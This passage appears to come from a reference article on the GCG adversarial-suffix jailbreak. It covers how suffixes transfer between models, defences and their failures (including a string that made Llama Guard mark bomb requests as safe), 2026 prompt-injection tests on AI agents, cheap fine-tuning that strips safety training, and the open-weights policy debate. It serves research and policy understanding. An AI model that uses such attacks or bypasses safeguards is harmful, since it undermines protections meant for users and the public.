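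Companies had also had time to react, though Kolter thought they had responded to the team's advance warning only by blocking the exact string that appeared in press coverage. He added that the attack had stopped working on ChatGPT for a while that autumn. ChatGPT would begin an answer and then withdraw it. He took this as a sign that OpenAI was testing a moderation model, but he had no confirmation.

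A more recent explanation is that suffixes transfer between models with similar internal representations. *AnchorRep* compares 20 models and finds that similarity and transfer correlate very strongly within a model family (0.91, where 1 is perfect) but negatively between families (−0.34). Similarity therefore can't explain why a suffix from Vicuna would work on an unrelated model. A symmetric measure of similarity also can't explain why transfer sometimes works better in one direction than the other. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Alibaba's Qwen, a less resistant model, than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. Outsiders cannot inspect the activations of GPT-3.5 or Claude, so the cause of the original transfer remains unknown.

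### Defences

An obvious defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and teach it to refuse. GCG made this slow, because finding one suffix for a 7B model took about 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU. The HarmBench researchers saved time by keeping a pool of 180 test cases and improving them as the model changed. In each of 500 rounds, they ran five steps of GCG on eight cases from the pool, then trained the model to make the attack's target phrase less likely and a fixed refusal more likely.

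They applied this to the base version of Mistral 7B, an open model. GCG then succeeded on only 5.9% of requests, compared with 69% for Zephyr, a chat model built on the same base without the defence. Training against this one attack did not produce the broader resistance of Llama 2-Chat. PAIR still succeeded on 48% of requests and TAP on 62%, compared with about 9% for each on the 7B Llama 2-Chat.

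In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a separate language model that labels a conversation as safe or unsafe. Kolter's team ran GCG on it the day it came out and found a string that made it label a request for bomb-making instructions as safe. The same string worked on all the other content they tried. Kolter acknowledged that Meta had not designed Llama Guard to withstand such attacks, but he thought it strange to rely on a filter that anyone could defeat by pasting in some text.

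He was also pessimistic about defences in general. He said that after ten years of work on the same problem in image recognition, the known remedies still reduced a model's performance so much that nobody used them. The AnchorRep researchers found a similar loss of performance when they retrained Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers, an earlier defence that alters a model's internal representations. No transferred suffix worked on the retrained model, but 77% of its replies to a set of harmless prompts were gibberish. Their own method kept the success rate of transferred suffixes at or below 1.1% on five models without producing gibberish, though TAP still succeeded on 42% of requests against the defended Llama 3.

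### Results on newer models

By 2026, suffixes computed on a small open model rarely worked on the closed models that researchers tried. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, studied a related threat, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to hijack an AI agent that reads it. They used GCG to compute text on Qwen3-4B, placed it around the hidden instruction and tried the result on other models.

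The attack succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded 7.7% of the time with text meant to work across tasks and 1.9% with text made for a single task. Larger Qwen models were much more vulnerable, at 22% to 36%. Hofer and colleagues tested only 20 pairs of tasks, chosen from those where the attack worked on Qwen3-4B. They also used a single source model, while the most transferable suffixes of 2023 came from several, so a broader search might do better. All four closed models have since had successors.

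The gradient added little in this setting. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's shortlist with random tokens, the attack succeeded about 33% of the time on Qwen3-4B, against 25% for standard GCG. TAP, which needs no access to the weights, did better than GCG on Qwen3-4B (45% against 24%). On GPT-5, TAP succeeded in under 5% of attempts, but with repeated attempts its best version succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs.

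Evidence on Meta's later safety training is harder to interpret. In AnchorRep's white-box tests, GCG succeeded on 5% of requests against Llama 3 8B and 77% against Mistral 7B, and the researchers attribute the difference to Meta's training. But in the same table, GCG also succeeded on only 5% of requests against Vicuna, which it had broken almost every time in 2023. In a separate experiment with another version of GCG, the paper reports that its defence lowered the success rate on Vicuna by 32 percentage points, so the rate without the defence must have been at least 32%. The low figure for Llama 3 may therefore reflect how the researchers ran or scored the attack as much as it reflects the model.

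Prompts in ordinary language can still get past Llama 3's training, even if the model resists suffixes well. In the same paper, TAP, which uses such prompts, succeeded on 50% of requests against the undefended model.

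## The dispute over open weights since 2023

Meta defended the open release of Llama 2 partly as a way to make AI safer. Touvron and colleagues wrote that companies tune their commercial chatbots in ways that outsiders often cannot see or reproduce, which holds back safety research. They argued that an open model would let academics, policymakers, industry and civil society look for risks and work on solutions together. Meta also made an economic argument, that small businesses could build on the Llama 2 models without paying for the pretraining, which took 3.3 million hours of GPU time. Touvron and colleagues concluded that open release is a net benefit to society "when done safely".

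Many of the safety measures that came with the release depended on the user's cooperation. Meta attached a licence and an acceptable use policy, wrote a guide for developers, and supplied sample code for filtering the model's inputs and outputs. It also told developers to run their own safety tests before deploying the model. Anyone who meant harm could ignore all of this, so the only remaining safeguard was the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

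The suffix attack supports part of Meta's argument, because within days of the release outsiders published a weakness that Meta had not reported. But finding a weakness does not fix it, and people soon disagreed about whether open weights had helped attackers or defenders more.

### Reactions in the summer of 2023

The Center for AI Safety, to which Zou and Wang belonged, wrote in its newsletter that the attack was another risk enabled by Meta's open model. Anyone can study such a model for weaknesses, and the resulting attacks also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, so one open model can endanger many other systems. The Center also objected that Meta could no longer guard against misuse of a model that anyone could download. It asked for more research on defences and advised against trusting AI systems where a malicious user could exploit them, but did not call for an end to open releases.

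Matt Fredrikson, who co-wrote the paper and teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, told the university that people can attack even a closed model with a trillion parameters by learning on smaller models that are free to download. He also said understanding how to mount an attack is often the first step towards a strong defence.

In *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) expected critics to cite the attack as a reason to oppose open source, and called this "a terrible argument". He compared it to older claims that publishing a program's code makes the program less secure. In his view, what researchers learn from open systems is essential for securing closed ones.

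The comparison with software is only partly convincing. Developers can usually fix a flaw in an ordinary program and send out an update. Nobody had a comparable fix for suffixes, and Schneier himself doubted that anyone would ever fully secure language models against them. Publicity therefore helped attackers at once, while defenders still had to find a fix. Keeping weights secret would not have removed the flaw, since the closed models had it too.

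Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to the attack. Metz (2023), in The New York Times, quotes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the findings. The article includes Meta's general reasons for openness, which were to speed up progress in AI and to understand the risks better, but no comment from Meta on the findings.

### Whether open weights made the attack possible

The Center's charge against Llama 2 was wrong about the 2023 attacks on closed models. The suffixes that worked on ChatGPT and Bard were generated using Vicuna and Guanaco, which descend from the first LLaMA. According to the Center's newsletter, that model had become public by accident. The 2023 results on closed models would have been the same if Meta had kept Llama 2 private. Llama 2 did contribute to later attacks, since HarmBench used Llama 2-Chat as one of its source models in 2024.

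The broader charge is better supported. GCG uses gradients, which can't be computed without a model's weights, so outsiders could not have computed these suffixes without an open model. Even if every model had been closed, attackers would have had other methods. Handwritten jailbreaks already worked, and later automatic attacks such as TAP don't require access to the target's weights. By 2026, suffixes computed on a small open model rarely worked on the closed models that researchers tried.

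Withholding model weights would still prevent attacks by people who can run GCG on a rented GPU but can't train a large model themselves. That is a real benefit, even if governments and large companies could continue to run GCG on models they train.

Keeping model weights closed would have greatly hindered research. By September 2023, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* was already examining ways to stop the new attacks. The HarmBench researchers and Qi and colleagues each later tested a defence that required changing an open model's weights. A developer could in principle do all such work in-house, but Meta, which had the weights of Llama 2 before anyone else, reported no attack of this kind.

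### Removing refusals by retraining

People who hold a model's weights have less need for a suffix, because they can retrain the model to stop refusing. In October 2023, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reported that this worked on all three published sizes of Llama 2-Chat, for less than $200 and on a single GPU. Afterwards, the 70B version refused about 1% of requests in two sets of harmful instructions and kept its abilities on two general benchmarks.

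A low refusal rate does not prove that the answers were accurate or useful, so this figure is not directly comparable with GCG's success rates. Still, users of a retrained model do not have to search for a suffix. Meta had also published the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training to remove.

Removing a model's safety training has since become faster and cheaper. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports doing this to Meta's next generation, Llama 3, in 5 minutes for the 8B version and 45 minutes for the 70B version, at a computing cost of less than $0.50 and $2.50 respectively. Newer techniques cut the time to one minute for the 8B version and 30 minutes for the 70B version. By the paper's estimate, such work took hundreds of GPU hours in 2022 and tens in 2023. The result can be shared as a file of under 100 megabytes, which anyone who has the weights can add to their own copy of the model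 without repeating the work.

Lermen and colleagues argue that developers should test for the risks of modification before they release a model. Meta's published safety tests measured how Llama 2-Chat behaved as released. Other people can alter the model at little cost, and the tests show little about how it behaves after they do.

A suffix matters most where the attacker can't retrain the model, as with closed models and services that other companies build on open ones. A customer of a service built on an open model can't change the copy on its servers, but can download the same weights, compute a suffix and paste it into the chat window. This white-box attack does not depend on transfer between different models, which has proved unreliable. A business that offers Llama 2-Chat to the public is therefore more exposed to suffix attacks than one that runs a model nobody else has.

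### What developers can do after a release

The company that runs a closed model can respond to an attack by blocking a known string, screening messages, updating the model or suspending an account. According to GovTech, OpenAI and Google adjusted their tools after hearing from the researchers, who warned that they could produce an endless supply of new strings. Blocking a single string does little to stop an attacker who can run the search again, but the company can keep responding.

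Meta could improve its next model but could not change the copies of Llama 2 that people already had. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), explains that a developer cannot withdraw weights after release or see how people use them. A website can take down its copy, but users can share theirs by other means. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed to have no central control. NTIA also notes that licence terms like Meta's can be hard to enforce.

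Closed models do not keep out every serious attacker. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted state-linked groups using ChatGPT for cyber operations. OpenAI could do so because it controlled access, which is an argument for closed models. NTIA pointed out that the case also suggests such groups may use closed models even when open ones are available.

### Publishing the code and warning the companies

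Zou and colleagues published the code for GCG along with the paper, arguing that the method was simple to implement, that similar techniques had already appeared in print, and that any dedicated team would eventually have discovered it. They thought the additional harm would be small for the time being because handwritten jailbreaks were already widespread, but expected the risk to grow as models began to act on their own.

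The claim that others would have found the method is credible, because GCG differs little from AutoPrompt, which had been public since 2020. The claim about harm explicitly covered only 2023. By 2026, researchers were testing GCG against AI agents that read emails and documents, a situation close to the one Zou and colleagues had worried about.

Metz reports that Zou and his colleagues disclosed some of the suffixes and held back others to limit misuse. On their project website, they showed examples they judged vague or indirect enough to do relatively little harm. Holding back suffixes offered limited protection, because anyone with a suitable GPU could use the code to make new ones. The code also let other researchers measure the attack and test defences.

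Accounts differ on which companies the researchers warned. Metz and Business Insider name Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the introduction to their paper, Zou and colleagues say they shared preliminary results with those three and Meta, and the Center for AI Safety lists the same four. The paper's ethics section and the project website mention only the companies that host the closed models.

These accounts are compatible if the reporters were asking who ran the commercial chatbots under attack. The paper is the most direct source, so Meta probably did get a warning. Metz reports that the other three companies were told earlier in the week of publication, which gave them a few days at most. A warning was less useful to Meta because it had already released Llama 2 and could not repair the copies people had downloaded.

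### Marginal risk and US policy

In 2024 the debate turned to what open weights add to the risks that already exist. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call this marginal risk and measure it against closed models and older technology such as search engines. They found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They argue that the disagreement arose partly because earlier studies had examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

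Their framework has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes. An analyst should:

1. specify the threat;
2. assess the risk that would exist without open models;
3. assess the defences that would exist without them;
4. present evidence of what releasing the weights adds;
5. consider how hard it is to defend against that addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

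These steps distinguish two threats in the 2023 dispute that the Center for AI Safety had raised together. In the first, a user wants a forbidden answer from someone else's closed model. That user could try a handwritten jailbreak even without open weights, and the provider could filter messages. In the 2023 tests, the transferred suffixes added a great deal of risk on GPT-3.5 and almost none on Claude 2. The provider can block each suffix, although the attacker can compute another.

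In the other threat, a person wants their own unrestricted model. Retraining is a cheap way to get one, and no provider can intervene. The harm depends on what the model can do that a search engine or a closed chatbot can't. Schneier considered only the first threat when he defended open source, so he did not answer the Center's complaint that Meta could no longer prevent misuse of its model.

NTIA adopted the idea of marginal risk in a report that President Biden had ordered in October 2023. The agency received 332 public comments and published the report in July 2024. Its argument about the risk to closed models was much the same as the Center for AI Safety's. NTIA wrote that experiments on open weights often help researchers find defences but can also show malicious actors new ways to exploit closed models, because the two kinds of model can share properties. The report covered this point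 briefly and gave more space to weapons, cyberattacks, abusive images and competition with other countries.

The report's definitions also make this risk easy to miss. NTIA excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and counted a risk as marginal only if larger models posed it differently from smaller ones. An attack on a closed model can start from a much smaller one, so these definitions fit it less well than they fit dangers that grow with a model's abilities. Zou and colleagues computed their transferred suffixes partly on models with 7 billion parameters, and the 2026 tests used one with 4 billion. NTIA acknowledged that its size limit left out many capable models but did not discuss the use of small models to attack closed ones.

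NTIA also asked how much danger a new release would add to that from weights already in circulation. By that standard, Llama 2 added nothing to the 2023 attacks on closed models, since the suffixes came from models that people could already download. A more capable open model could add much more to the danger from retraining. NTIA judged in July 2024 that no model then available, open or closed, helped people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons more than the internet did. But NTIA expected open models to match the abilities of the leading closed ones within months or years, so its judgement could not be relied on for later models.

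NTIA (2024) concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, track how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, and prepare to restrict access if necessary. In the accompanying fact sheet, the agency presented this as support for making powerful models widely available. In the report itself, it identified a problem with waiting for evidence: researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so proof of a serious danger might come only when nobody could take the weights back.
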